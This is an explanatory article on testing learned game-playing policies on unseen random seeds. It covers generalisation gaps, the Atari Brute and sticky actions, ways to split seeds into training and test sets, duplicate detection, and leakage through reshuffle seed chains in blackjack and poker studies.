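# Testing learned game policies on unseen random seeds

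## Seeds, simulated games and the need for unseen tests

In reinforcement learning, a computer learns a game by playing it many times and adjusting its play to raise its score. The result is a policy, a rule that chooses each action from what the player can observe at that moment. The rule is now usually a neural network. Training takes place in a simulator, which generates shuffled decks, dice rolls and level layouts from a starting number called a seed. The same seed gives the same game every time. A policy may therefore score well on its training seeds because it fits those particular games, and the training score alone cannot distinguish this from skill. Testing on unseen seeds means running the finished policy on games from seeds not used in its training and comparing its score there with its training score.

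### From a seed to a deck or a level

A computer following a fixed program cannot produce truly random numbers, so it uses a pseudo-random number generator. This is a deterministic algorithm that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence that looks random, called the stream. The same generator always produces the same stream from the same seed.

A random number generator small enough to work by hand multiplies the last number by 3, divides by 31 and keeps the remainder. Seed 8 gives the stream 24, 10, 30 and so on; seed 9 gives 27, 19, 26. Suppose a program uses these numbers to shuffle four cards that start in the order ace, king, queen, jack. It picks them one at a time. With four cards left, it divides the next number by four and uses the remainder to choose a card: 0 for the first in the row, 1 for the second, and so on. With three cards left it divides by three, then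 by two.

| Cards left | Seed 8 | Seed 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24, remainder 0: ace | 27, remainder 3: jack |
| 3 | 10, remainder 1: queen | 19, remainder 1: king |
| 2 | 30, remainder 0: king | 26, remainder 0: ace |
| 1 | jack | queen |

Two neighbouring seeds put every card in a different place. Real simulators use generators with far more possible states, but they turn a seed into a shuffled deck in the same way.

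Game levels can also be built by algorithm from a seed instead of by hand, which is called procedural generation. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character runs from the far left of a level to a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill on contact. The seed determines the whole level, and there are 2<sup>32</sup> possible seeds, a little over four billion. A seed can also affect what happens after the start. In Procgen, a later set of 16 procedurally generated games described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020), the generator determines the layout and where and when creatures appear. In one of the games, the enemies' apparently random decisions also depend on the level seed.

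One specific game of this kind, such as the deck from seed 8 or a single CoinRun level, is an environment. One play of it from start to end is an episode. A policy can play thousands of episodes in the same environment.

### What a memorised game is worth

In a guessing game with the four-card deck, the player names a card, the program turns over the top one, and a match scores a point. The game ends when no cards remain. A policy trained only on seed 8 could end up as a fixed list of guesses (ace, queen, king, jack) that scores 4 out of 4 in every episode while ignoring the cards it is shown. When the seed is fixed and the rules are deterministic, a list of actions is enough for a perfect score. The same list scores 0 on the deck from seed 9 and averages 1 over all possible orders of the cards.

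A policy that has learned the game might name, at random, one of the cards it has not yet seen. Its chance of a match is 1 in 4 on the first card, then 1 in 3, then 1 in 2, and the last card is certain. It therefore averages about 2.08 points on any deck, and no policy can average more on well-shuffled decks. The list scores almost twice as much as this policy on seed 8 but only about half as much on fresh decks, so someone who ranked the two by their training scores would pick the wrong one.

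A policy's score on the environments it trained on is its in-sample performance. Its score on environments that played no part in training, or in choosing among trained policies, is its out-of-sample performance. The generalisation gap is the first minus the second:

generalisation gap = in-sample performance − out-of-sample performance

For the list, the gap is 4 − 1 = 3 points. For the honest guesser it is zero on average.

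Neural networks also produce gaps of this kind. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained networks on small grid mazes, each determined by a seed, in which a perfect episode earns 2.1 points. The best networks trained on ten mazes scored 2.1 on those mazes but −0.1 on unseen ones, while the best trained on 10,000 mazes scored 2.1 on both.

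### Three kinds of seed

The honest guesser needs its own random numbers to pick among the unseen cards, and those numbers also come from a seed. Researchers use the word "seed" for at least three different things.

The game seed fixes the deck, the level or the dice rolls, so changing it gives a different game. A second seed determines the policy's own random choices during play; many policies output a probability for each action and then draw an action from those probabilities. Changing only this seed gives another attempt by the same policy at the same game. The training-run seed sets the network's initial weights and the random actions the learner uses to explore, so changing it gives a different policy.

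Careful experimenters seed the game's randomness separately from the players'. In *Seeding for Success*, a study of luck in board and card games, Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) gave one seed to all game events, such as shuffles and dice throws, and a separate seed to each computer player. They could then hold the shuffles fixed and play 1,000 games in which only the players' choices varied. As a check, they also fixed every seed, and each game played out identically. Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for games of this sort, has a similar separation. According to its reference page, *Env* (Farama Foundation), a seed passed to the reset function sets the environment's random number generator, while the random sampling of actions takes its own seed. A later reset without a seed continues the same random sequence, so one seed can produce a long series of different episodes.

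Published papers use "seed" in different senses. In the CoinRun paper a level comes from a "seed", but the results are averages "across 5 seeds", by which Cobbe and colleagues mean five repetitions of the whole training. They also state that every seed in one comparison used the same training set, which makes sense only if "seed" means a training run. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses "training seeds" and "test seeds" for randomly drawn starting positions of simulated carts and robot arms. So a result "over five seeds" may come from five unseen games, or from five policies that all played the games they trained on. The second kind of result measures how reliable the training is, not how well the policies play unseen games.

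### Atari and the Brute

For years the main testing ground for learned game policies had, in effect, one seed per game. The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, lets programs play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. Neither the console nor the software that emulates it had a source of randomness, so each game began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same outcome. Researchers trained a policy on a game and reported its score on that same game, as they did with DQN, the neural-network method that made the platform famous in 2015 by reaching human-level scores on many of the games.

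Some researchers suspected that such scores could come from memory, and built a program called the Brute to show it. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the program. The Brute keeps a tree of every sequence of actions and screens it has met, with the points each one earned. Because the game never varies, the Brute needs to try an action only once at a given point in the tree to learn its result. It replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. It cannot judge a screen that it reaches by a new route.

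Under an earlier protocol from 2015, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. When Machado and colleagues reran the Brute on five games for 50 million frames, it scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but did badly on the other three.

Their remedy was to add a small amount of noise, which they called sticky actions. At each step, the emulator carries out the policy's chosen action with probability 0.75 and otherwise repeats the previous step's action. A policy that responds to the screen can correct for this slight delay, whereas a memorised list of actions continues unchanged. If the list contains twenty changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about three in a thousand, and after one late change the remaining actions no longer match the state of the game.

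| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Machado and colleagues also reviewed other ways of adding randomness then in use. One was to begin each test episode with a random number of idle steps, and another was to start from a random point in a human player's game. Both left everything after the starting point deterministic, and methods like the Brute still did well under them. Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions with a repeat probability of 0.25 for Atari experiments. However, they did not ask for separate test games for each policy. They proposed the average score over the last episodes of training as a standard measure.

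### Why noise does not make a game new

Sticky actions exposed the Brute because the Brute ignores where it is. A neural network that takes the screen as input can instead memorise what to do at each place in a particular maze. A stuck action pushes it a cell or two off its path, but it can have memorised what to do there too, and the walls and prizes haven't moved. This kind of noise doesn't prevent memorisation from working in the guessing game either. If a quarter of the guesses after the first turn into repeats of the previous one, the memorised list for seed 8 still averages 3.25 points out of 4, because the deck is still the one from seed 8. That is well above what the honest guesser earns without noise.

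Zhang and colleagues took networks that had trained without noise and tested them on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions, or both. Networks that failed on unseen mazes kept their high scores in all three conditions. The noisy test did not clearly separate a network trained on 10 mazes from one trained on 10,000 at any level of stickiness, although the two scored far apart on unseen mazes.

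They also tried adding the noise during training to prevent memorising. To make memorising easy to spot, they randomly flipped the sign of each prize in the training mazes, with the maze's seed fixing the result, so that there was no general rule to learn and any good score had to come from memory. On small training sets, the networks still scored nearly the maximum, with or without sticky actions. Random starting positions slightly improved scores on unseen mazes. The experiment covers only small mazes and one learning algorithm, but it shows that a policy can pass the noisy test without having learned anything that transfers.

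Some evidence, however, suggests that noise can help training. When Cobbe and colleagues replaced a fraction of the actions with random ones while training on 500 CoinRun levels, performance on unseen levels improved more than with any of the standard remedies for overfitting they tried. They could detect this improvement only because they tested on unseen levels. They expected less benefit in games that already involve a lot of chance. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues concluded that sticky actions "only superficially address the underlying problem", which is that the policy keeps meeting almost the same states.

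Atari policies remained brittle even when trained with sticky actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran policies trained with sticky actions at the usual 0.25 on altered versions of the same games, most of them easier. In one, all the cars on the road the player must cross stand still. Even IMPALA, which held up best among the methods that learn from raw pixels, lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games, while human volunteers improved on 13 of them. Changing the rules or look of a game is a harsher test than using a new seed under the old rules, so the size of the drop is not a generalisation gap in the sense above.

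### An early call for separate environments

The alternative to noise is to test in different environments, a proposal older than the Atari platform. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues defined evaluation overfitting as doing well in a test without doing well across the conditions the test is supposed to represent. They worried mainly that designers who tune a learning algorithm on one public benchmark gradually build knowledge of that benchmark into it, often without meaning to. In the extreme case, a program that starts with the best policy for Mountain Car, a familiar exercise in driving an underpowered car uphill, will beat every program that has to learn one.

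They proposed defining a distribution over environments, letting the designer tune on some draws from it, and testing on new draws. In their own trial they compared three families of learner on randomly altered versions of Mountain Car and two similar tasks. For each family they tried 3,024 configurations on 25 tuning environments, then ran the best one on 100 new environments. They were testing learning algorithms, which started learning from scratch in each of the 100. A test of a finished policy also keeps the tuning and test environments separate, but the policy doesn't learn during the test.

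Whiteson and colleagues' view that overfitting to the training data is "typically not a concern" in reinforcement learning has aged badly. They reasoned that a simulator can supply unlimited fresh data for each evaluation, but that is true only if its next game differs from the last one. The Atari emulator produced the same game every time, and a procedural generator running on a short list of seeds has much the same problem: policies that trained on a fixed sequence of Procgen levels learned almost nothing general. By 2018, Zhang and colleagues were recommending separate training and test sets even for games with a lot of randomness, and CoinRun had made such sets easy to produce, since a new test level needs only a new seed.

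## Drawing separate sets of training and test environments

New seeds are easy to generate, but two lists with no seeds in common can still produce the same games. To prevent this overlap, an experimenter lists everything that varies by chance, decides what to hold out, assigns each item to the training, validation or test set, and records these assignments before training begins.

### What varies, and what to hold out

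Procedurally generated video games have many sources of chance, whereas some games have one, such as the dice in backgammon. In all 16 Procgen games the seed determines the images and backgrounds, and an appendix by Cobbe and colleagues lists what else it controls in each. In Maze it determines the layout and size of the maze, from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 cells. In Leaper, where the player crosses roads and a river, it sets the number of lanes and the timing of the cars and logs. In BossFight, a duel with a large enemy ship, it sets the ship's health, the number of rounds and the order of its attacks. A policy can memorise an order of attacks as well as a map of walls, so a list of what the seed controls should include things that don't show on the first screen.

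Opponents also vary, and in some games they matter more than the seed. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a combat game in which two teams of up to five characters fight on one of 52 hand-designed maps. The same map, teams, starting places and actions always produce the same game, so the only randomness during play comes from the players. Reserving seeds for testing would therefore hold out almost nothing, so the designers reserved maps instead: 0 to 41 for training, 42 to 46 for validation (choosing among trained policies) and 47 to 51 for the final test.

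They also varied the opponents. A claim about new maps and new opponents has to be tested in games where both are new. Their own policies played validation games on four of the five validation maps against four opponents, two of which the policies never met in training. The designers left out map 45 because their scripted opponents cannot navigate it, and wins there would have reflected that fault.

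In games where the seed determines the environment, everything that follows from one starting seed belongs in the same set. This includes the level, every position a player can reach in it, every later deal from the same stream, and any seed the program computes during play. For example, if a card program deals a series of hands from seed 8, an experimenter who trains on the first 40 and tests on the next ten has to be certain that no training run went past hand 40. Assigning the whole series to one set avoids this problem. Recorded positions from one game also belong together, because neighbouring positions are nearly identical and a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets.

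A seed identifies an environment only together with the game's settings. In Procgen, for example, seed 17 produces different levels on easy and hard. The organisers of a 2020 Procgen competition limited training to 200 levels per game. In a forum thread, *How are you enforcing the usage of 200 training seeds once submitted?*, one participant worried that training on the easy version of a game and then the hard one would get round the limit, unless the two versions shared the allowance of 200.

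### Ranges, random draws and hashes

The simplest way to divide seeds is by range. Procgen has settings for the lowest seed and the number of levels, so one experimenter can train on seeds 0 to 499 and another on 1000 to 1499. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a small policy that plays a research version of the shooter Doom. They used separate seed ranges for designing the experiment, checking the measurements, training, collecting further training data and testing. The extra training games had seeds starting at 720000, and the main tests had seeds starting at 850000 and 860000. Such a split is easy to check, but it relies on different seeds producing unrelated games, and some random number generators give related streams for related seeds.

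Drawing seeds at random from the whole seed space avoids any pattern in the numbering. The experimenter must then save the lists of seeds, since they can't be reconstructed from two endpoints as a range can. The safest method is to draw all the seeds at once, without repeats, and divide them between the sets, because two separate draws can put the same seed in both sets.

Neither method suits a growing collection of environments, such as hand-made maps or recorded deals. People often shuffle the list with a fixed seed and split it at some point, which works until someone adds an item. For instance, a program might shuffle four levels, A to D, using the small generator from the four-card example with seed 9, and assign the first half to training. Someone then adds levels E and F and runs the same program again.

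| Levels in the list | Order after shuffling | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | D, B, A, C | D, B | A, C |
| 6 | D, F, C, B, E, A | D, F, C | B, E, A |

Level B has moved from training to test and level C from test to training, although the shuffling seed never changed. A policy trained last month on D and B would now be tested on B as if the level were unseen. With a long list and an 80/20 split, a new shuffle puts about 80% of the old test items in the training set.

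Experimenters can assign levels to sets by hashing the levels' names. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random, and the same text always gives the same number. The experimenter hashes each name with a standard function such as SHA-256, divides the result by 100 and keeps the remainder. Levels with remainders from 0 to 79 are used for training, 80 to 89 for validation, and 90 to 99 for testing. Because each assignment depends only on the level's name, adding new levels doesn't move existing ones, and two laboratories using this method will assign each level to the same set without exchanging lists.

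The set sizes will then only roughly match the plan. Of 1,000 levels, about 100 (usually 80 to 120) will land in the test set, but with only six levels the test set may be empty. The name must identify the whole unit, or two recordings of the same deal can end up in different sets. The hash function must also stay the same between runs. Python's built-in hash for text normally changes each time the program starts, which would reshuffle the sets.

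### Freezing the lists

The seed lists should be written down in final form before training starts, along with the game's version and settings. Shin and colleagues wrote down the plan for each experiment before opening its seeds and took a SHA-256 hash of the text. If anyone later changes even one seed in the file, the hash no longer matches. The hash does not prove when the file was written unless a dated copy of it is kept somewhere the experimenters can't edit.

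A saved seed is useful only while the program still generates the same game from it. The maintainers of Procgen have left known bugs in the games unfixed so that published results stay reproducible. Hawili and colleagues ran a tournament of 7,200 games twice, and every game came out the same, but they promise exact repeats only on the same model of graphics processor with the same software. It therefore helps to store a fingerprint of each starting position with its seed, so that later users can regenerate the position and check whether an update has changed the test set.

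### The Procgen protocol and the chance of a collision

Cobbe and colleagues, who designed Procgen, recommend training a policy on 500 levels of each game for 200 million steps on the hard setting, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps on the easy setting. They then test it on the full distribution of levels. They chose 500 levels because their policies began to generalize to new levels near that point, and because repeating the experiment with many different training sets, the largest of 100,000 levels, would have taken too much computation.

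The full distribution includes the training levels. Elsewhere, the same paper describes the test levels as "held out" and "unseen". An entrant in the 2020 competition noticed the difference and asked in the forum thread *Do evalution levels appear in training phase?* whether the two sets would overlap. The answer was that each game has 2<sup>32</sup> levels, which makes repeats unlikely. In reply to another entrant, the_raven_chaser, the organisers gave test settings that do not exclude the training levels, with no limit on the number of levels and a starting seed of 0.

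If a game has 2<sup>32</sup> equally likely levels and a policy has trained on 200 of them, each test episode has a 200 in 4.3 billion chance of using a training level. Over 10,000 episodes, the expected number of such overlaps is about 0.0005, or about one for every 2,000 runs of the whole test. If the generator could produce only half as many levels, the expected number would double but remain negligible.

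The same reasoning covers two sets drawn separately at random, provided that neither list repeats a seed within itself:

expected shared seeds = training seeds × test seeds ÷ possible seeds

| Possible seeds | Training seeds | Test seeds | Expected shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>32</sup> | 200 | 10,000 | 0.0005 |
| 2<sup>32</sup> | 500 | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 2<sup>32</sup> | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
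| 2<sup>32</sup> | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2.3 |
| 65,536 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,526 |

The last row describes a program that keeps only 16 bits of the seed, which leaves 65,536 possible seeds. About 15% of the test games would then be training games. Suppose a policy scores 10 on games it trained on and 6 on new ones. Its test score would be about 6.6, and the measured generalisation gap would be about 3.4 points instead of 4. A larger test set doesn't correct this, because the share of training games in it depends only on how much of the seed space the training set covers.

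For Procgen that share is about one in twenty million, so leaving the training levels in the test does no practical harm. Still, a program can compare the lists of training and test seeds and remove any duplicates in well under a second, which guarantees that the two sets don't overlap.

### Different seeds, same game

Discarding shared seeds doesn't guarantee different games. In the four-card example, the generator's 30 usable seeds produce only 22 different decks. Seed 30 gives the stream 28, 22, 4, which produces the same deck as seed 8. A policy that memorised the deck from seed 8 would therefore score 4 out of 4 on seed 30, and comparing the seed lists wouldn't reveal the duplicate deck.

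Sometimes the program discards part of the seed. Python's standard generator ignores a minus sign, so seeds 5 and −5 produce the same random numbers. In a December 2025 change to Python's documentation, *Clarify that random.seed() discards the sign of an integer input*, Andrej and Turner mention splitting training and test data as a case where this might cause users problems. Someone who trained on seeds 1 to 1,000 and tested on −1 to −1,000 would be testing on the training set.

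Shin and colleagues found that different seeds in Doom often produce the same game. They used a scripted player that reads the enemies' exact positions and follows fixed rules, so it always plays a given game the same way. In a scene where enemies close in on the player, 200 seeds produced only 103 distinct games. Of those seeds, 98 produced the same game, and the other 102 each produced a different one. Two further ranges of 100 seeds each produced 47 and 58 distinct games.

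The number of distinct games also depended on the computer. In a second scene, set in a corridor, the same 200 seeds gave 94 distinct games on a Windows machine, where 107 of the seeds produced the same game. On a Linux machine, all 200 games were different. A check for duplicates therefore has to run on the machine that will run the test. It also needs to compare the training range of seeds with the test range, which these counts did not do, because a game that turns up for half the seeds in one range may well turn up in the next.

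#### Finding duplicates

The check that needs the least computation is to start the game from each seed, save the complete starting state, hash it and look for matching hashes. The hash must exclude the seed and any serial number or clock reading, since these would make every hash different. It should also exclude decoration, because two mazes that differ only in their wallpaper have the same solution but would otherwise get different hashes.

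Different games can also have the same starting state. Two backgammon games start from the same board and diverge at the first roll. In StarPilot, a Procgen shooting game, the seed determines when each enemy appears, so two quite different levels may look alike on the first screen. Including the generator's internal state in the hash would distinguish such games, but it would also distinguish seeds that produce the same game from different internal states.

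Hashing whole games deals with this. The experimenter runs a fixed player, or a fixed list of actions, on every seed and hashes everything that happened: the positions, the rewards and the moment the game ended. Shin and colleagues grouped their seeds by the record of a scripted player's game. The player has to be good enough to get past the early obstacles. If it walks into the first pit on every level, levels that differ only after that pit will get the same hash. Even a good player covers only one route through each level, so two seeds that match for one player might differ for another. Running two or three different players makes a false match less likely.

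#### What duplicates do to the sample

When the copies lie entirely within the test set they don't leak anything, but they make the test smaller than it looks. Suppose the aim is to learn how well a policy plays across different games, and the policy plays each game the same way every time. An average over the 200 Doom seeds gives 98 times as much weight to one game as to any other. If scores vary equally from game to game, the average is only as precise as one over

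200² ÷ (98² + 102 × 1²) = 40,000 ÷ 9,706 ≈ 4.1

different games. Counting each distinct game once brings the sample back to 103. Shin and colleagues did this throughout, and calculated their error bars from distinct games. One of their tests had 30 seeds but only 18 games. The policy hit 84.1% of its shots over the seeds and 83.8% over the games, so in that case the repeats hardly affected the estimate itself. Error bars that treated the 30 seeds as independent would have been too narrow.

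Counting each game once slightly changes what the average measures. An experimenter who wants the average score on games as the program deals them should keep the repeats, because a future player will meet them just as often. The average then depends largely on the score in one game, and the experimenter should say so.

Replaying the same seeds adds no information if neither the game nor the policy has any new randomness. Shin and colleagues ran the same 100 seeds in two sessions, with five players and the same imposed delays. In 498 of the 500 combinations of seed and player, the second session reproduced the first exactly. They took this as evidence that the experiment was repeatable and did not count it as extra data. In MARL-BattleGrounds, the scripted team TDM-Beta played one endgame position 256 times against another scripted team. Neither side had any randomness, so all 256 games were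 identical and ended in a draw.

#### Mirror images and other near-copies

An exact hash does not match games that differ only by a symmetry. A maze and its mirror image have different hashes. So do two bridge deals that are identical except that hearts and spades are swapped, even though they pose the same problem when played without bidding or trumps. To catch these duplicates, the experimenter generates every symmetric version of an environment, sorts the versions by a fixed rule and hashes the first one. All the versions then get the same hash and go into the same set.

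How much training on a level helps a policy with that level's mirror image depends on how the policy was trained. A network that has memorised "turn left at the second gap" gets no benefit in a mirrored maze, where the correct move is to turn right. But some researchers flip or rotate the screens during training to produce more varied data, and the mirror image of a training level is hardly new to a policy trained on flipped screens. The winning team in the 2020 Procgen competition tried flips and rotations but found that random shifts of the picture worked more consistently.

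Near-copies can also be deliberate. In the MARL-BattleGrounds tournament, each pair of entrants plays 200 games as 100 matched pairs. Both games in a matched pair use the same map and seed, but the teams swap ends so that neither gains from its starting place. Hawili and colleagues treat each matched pair as one unit when they calculate error bars, since its two games are far from independent. If neither entrant makes random choices, the matched pairs also repeat, because five test maps and two arrangements of the ends allow at most ten different games among the 200.

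### Hidden seeds and seeds drawn late

Published test seeds no longer count as unseen once people train policies on them or repeatedly adjust a method to raise the test score. Competition organisers therefore keep some test seeds secret. In the 2019 Obstacle Tower Challenge, where a policy climbs a procedurally generated tower, the organisers scored entries on towers whose seeds they had not released.

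*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 Procgen competition, in which entrants submitted code for training a policy and the organisers ran it. In the rounds that tested generalisation, the code could train a policy for 8 million steps on 200 levels of each game, with a limit of two hours on one graphics processor. The organisers then tested the policy on 1,000 randomly sampled levels. Their system deleted large files from the submissions, which made it harder to submit a policy trained elsewhere.

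The organisers enforced the limit of 200 themselves rather than relying on the entrants' honesty. In *Selecting seeds during training*, an entrant called Leckofunny asked how to give each parallel copy of the game its own seed, and Mohanty replied that the organisers would force the limit every time the code created an environment.

Test levels need little secrecy when they are sampled after training from about four billion possibilities, because no list of them exists beforehand. The organisers did hide four entire games, which were written for the competition. In the second round, these games made up half the total score and six public games made up the other half. The hidden games guarded against the evaluation overfitting that Whiteson and colleagues had warned about, since testing on new seeds of the public games would not expose a method tuned to those games.

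Organisers who must choose the seeds in advance can at least show that they didn't change them later by publishing a hash of the list before the competition and the list itself afterwards. If there is only a single 32-bit seed, anyone with an ordinary computer can find it by hashing all four billion possibilities. Organisers can make this search impractical by adding a long random text to the seed before hashing it and revealing both at the end.

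From January 2027, the maintainers of the MARL-BattleGrounds tournament will run each entrant's training script themselves, on a machine with no network connection. They will draw the seed at random only when the entrant's games are due, so they won't have to keep it secret during training and no team can train on it. They will publish the seed with the results.

In this game, however, drawing the seeds late protects less than it seems to. The seed affects only the players' own random choices, and five of the nine entrants in the trial season never make any. Games between two such entrants come out the same whatever the seed. Everyone who has the game also has the test maps, and Hawili and colleagues acknowledge that only the rule against training on those maps protects these games. The maintainers will audit trained policies for signs of such training and bar offenders for 12 seasons. In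 a game like CoinRun, where the seed determines the whole level, drawing the seeds late would hide the entire test set.

Publishing the seed also lets anyone with the same hardware and software replay the games and check the scores. It can't show that the maintainers drew only one seed, but taking the seed from a public lottery on a date announced beforehand would.

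## How reshuffles and resets carry training seeds into the test set

The experimenter chooses the seeds on the training and test lists, but programs compute more seeds while they run. A card simulator needs a new seed at each reshuffle, and a program that trains on 64 copies of a game at once needs one for each copy. These derived seeds can bring training games into the test even when the two lists have no number in common.

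### The reshuffle rule in a blackjack study

Lakhani and Pienaar (2025), in *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives*, trained a small neural network to play blackjack, in which the player draws cards to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The cards come from a shoe, a box that holds several shuffled decks. The training set was a single "night" of 1,000 hands. The program reshuffled the shoe whenever fewer than half its cards remained, and it computed the seed for each reshuffle from the previous seed by a known rule:

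ω(i+1) = f(ω(i))

Here ω(0) is the starting seed, ω(i) is the seed after i reshuffles, and f is a deterministic function. The starting seed therefore determines every shoe of the night.

The test set was 10,000 nights, none of which had the same starting seed as the training night. Lakhani and Pienaar wanted no test shoe to match a training shoe or derive from one. The condition they printed for this compares seeds at the same position in the night:

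training seed i ≠ test seed i, for every position i and every test night

This is too weak for their aim. Suppose a test night starts from the training night's sixth seed. Its first shoe is then the training night's sixth, its second is the seventh, and so on. If each night has 35 shoes, the test night replays 30 shoes from training. The two nights still have different seeds at every position, because the test night is always five steps ahead (unless the chain of seeds loops back on itself). If f never maps two different seeds to the same one, the printed condition only requires the starting seeds to differ.

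The trained policy would play a repeated shoe exactly as before, because it always takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability, and its only inputs are its own total, the dealer's visible card and whether it holds an ace that can count as 11. It can't recognise a particular shoe from these inputs, but training can still fit its choices to the hands that the training shoes happened to contain.

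A sufficient condition compares every position with every other:

training seed i ≠ test seed j, for all positions i and j and every test night

No seed used during the training night may be used during the test nights. If the program can produce the same shoe from two different seeds, the experimenter has to compare the shoes as well.

When nothing reseeds the game during play, comparing starting seeds is enough to check that no training seeds are in the test set. In another task from the same study, drones steer around moving obstacles, and one seed sets the obstacles' orbits and the drones' starting points for the whole game. Lakhani and Pienaar tested that policy on 1,000 other seeds, none of which could lead back to the training game because the game never derives new seeds.

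### What shared shoes do to the test

The damage in blackjack depends on f, which Lakhani and Pienaar leave general, and on how the experimenter numbers the nights. As an illustration that does not use their study's settings, suppose f adds 1 to the seed, the shoe holds six decks (312 cards), and a hand takes about 5.4 cards. The program then reshuffles after about 29 hands, so a night takes about 35 shoes. If the training night starts from seed 0, it uses seeds 0 to 34. The test nights start from seeds 1 to 10,000, and night n uses seeds n to n + 34.

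Thirty-four test nights reuse training shoes. Night 1 contains 34 of them, and the number falls by one each night to a single shoe on night 34. The total is 595, less than 0.2% of the 350,000 shoes in the test. Even if the policy's return were five percentage points higher on training shoes, the test average would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points. A shorter test with the same numbering would be affected far more, because the nights nearest the training seed would make up more of it.

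| Test nights | Nights with training shoes | Training shoes as share of test | Distinct test shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 56% | 64 of 1,050 |
| 100 | 34 | 17% | 134 of 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 1.7% | 1,034 of 35,000 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 0.17% | 10,034 of 350,000 |

A worse problem with the longest test is that its nights largely repeat each other. Night 500 and night 501 have 34 of their 35 shoes in common. The 10,000 nights contain only 10,034 distinct shoes, enough for about 287 independent nights. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be from the true value, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent nights. The true standard error is therefore about six times (√35) the one calculated by treating all 10,000 nights as independent.

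In the study, the return on the money staked varied from night to night with a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points for most policies. An experimenter who used the numbering in the illustration would report a standard error of 0.03 points when the true figure was about 0.18. Comparing the training seeds with the test seeds wouldn't reveal the problem, because the repeats are all inside the test set.

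Drawing the starting seeds at random from 2<sup>32</sup> possibilities almost removes both problems, even if f still adds 1. The chance that any of the 10,000 test nights overlaps the training night falls to about 1 in 6,000. The expected number of overlapping pairs among the test nights falls to about 0.8, from roughly 340,000 when the nights start from consecutive seeds.

### Chains that merge

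A rule that scrambles the seed more thoroughly can cause a different problem by turning two different seeds into the same one. If f squares the seed and keeps the last two digits, seeds 8 and 42 both lead to 64, since 8² is 64 and 42² is 1,764. Each seed depends only on the one before it, so two nights that reach the same seed have identical shoes from then on.

The same-position condition would catch this case, because both nights reach 64 at their second shoe. It misses chains that reach a common seed at different times, as when one night starts from seed 8 and another from seed 4:

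| Shoe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night from seed 8 | 8 | 64 | 96 | 16 | 56 | 36 | 96 | 16 |
| Night from seed 4 | 4 | 16 | 56 | 36 | 96 | 16 | 56 | 36 |

The two nights never have the same seed at the same position, however long they last. But both soon start repeating the same four seeds (16, 56, 36 and 96), so almost every shoe dealt on one night is also dealt on the other.

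Larger seeds make it less likely that two nights will reach the same seed. If f behaves like a random function on 32-bit seeds, about 14 pairs of shoes among the 350,000 in the test would lead to the same next seed by chance, and the two nights in each pair would use the same seeds from then on. With 64-bit seeds, the expected number of pairs falls to about three billionths. If f never maps two different seeds to the same value, separate chains can't merge, but a test night can still start partway along the training chain.

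### A poker test on the training deals

*LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reused training seeds in its first evaluation. The study compared a small neural network with a language model at a simplified version of Leduc, a miniature poker game, and trained three policies of each type. Each training run had a number s (20260800, 20260801 or 20260802), and its 200 training games used seeds s to s + 199. In the first evaluation, each policy played 60 games on seeds s + 10 to s + 69. Every evaluation game therefore reused a training game's seeds for both the cards and the opponent's random choices, and the policy sat in the same seat.

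The consecutive run numbers caused further overlaps. The three runs shared 198 of their 200 training seeds, so comparing them is a weak test of how the results depend on the training deals. In the first evaluation, the three policies of each type played 180 games on only 62 different seeds.

Luan and colleagues include a check for overlap with earlier data in their audit method, but they don't explain how they noticed this case. To fix it, they wrote down a new schedule before running any more games, with test seeds starting at 30260800, 30261800 and 30262800. None of the new test seeds had been used in training or the first evaluation, and no two runs shared a test seed. The same six policies then played 360 new games without further training. Luan and colleagues kept the first results as a separate record.

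The overlap could hardly have helped the language model replay deals it remembered. In the new games, two of its three policies raised whenever the rules allowed and the third never raised, so none seems to have based its play on its cards. The new seeds also produced few new deals, because the simplified game has only 120 possible deals and 200 random ones would include about 81% of them. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they checked for reused streams of random numbers but not for repeated positions.

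Luan and colleagues found a similar overlap in a separate experiment with Connect Four and left it in place. Connect Four has no cards or dice, so the seeds affect only the players' random choices. A third of the test games were against an opponent that moved at random, and all of these used seeds from the first 200 training games. A game with a repeated seed can still go differently if the policy's moves have changed since the training game. They therefore presented the results as performance on that fixed schedule, not against newly sampled opponents.

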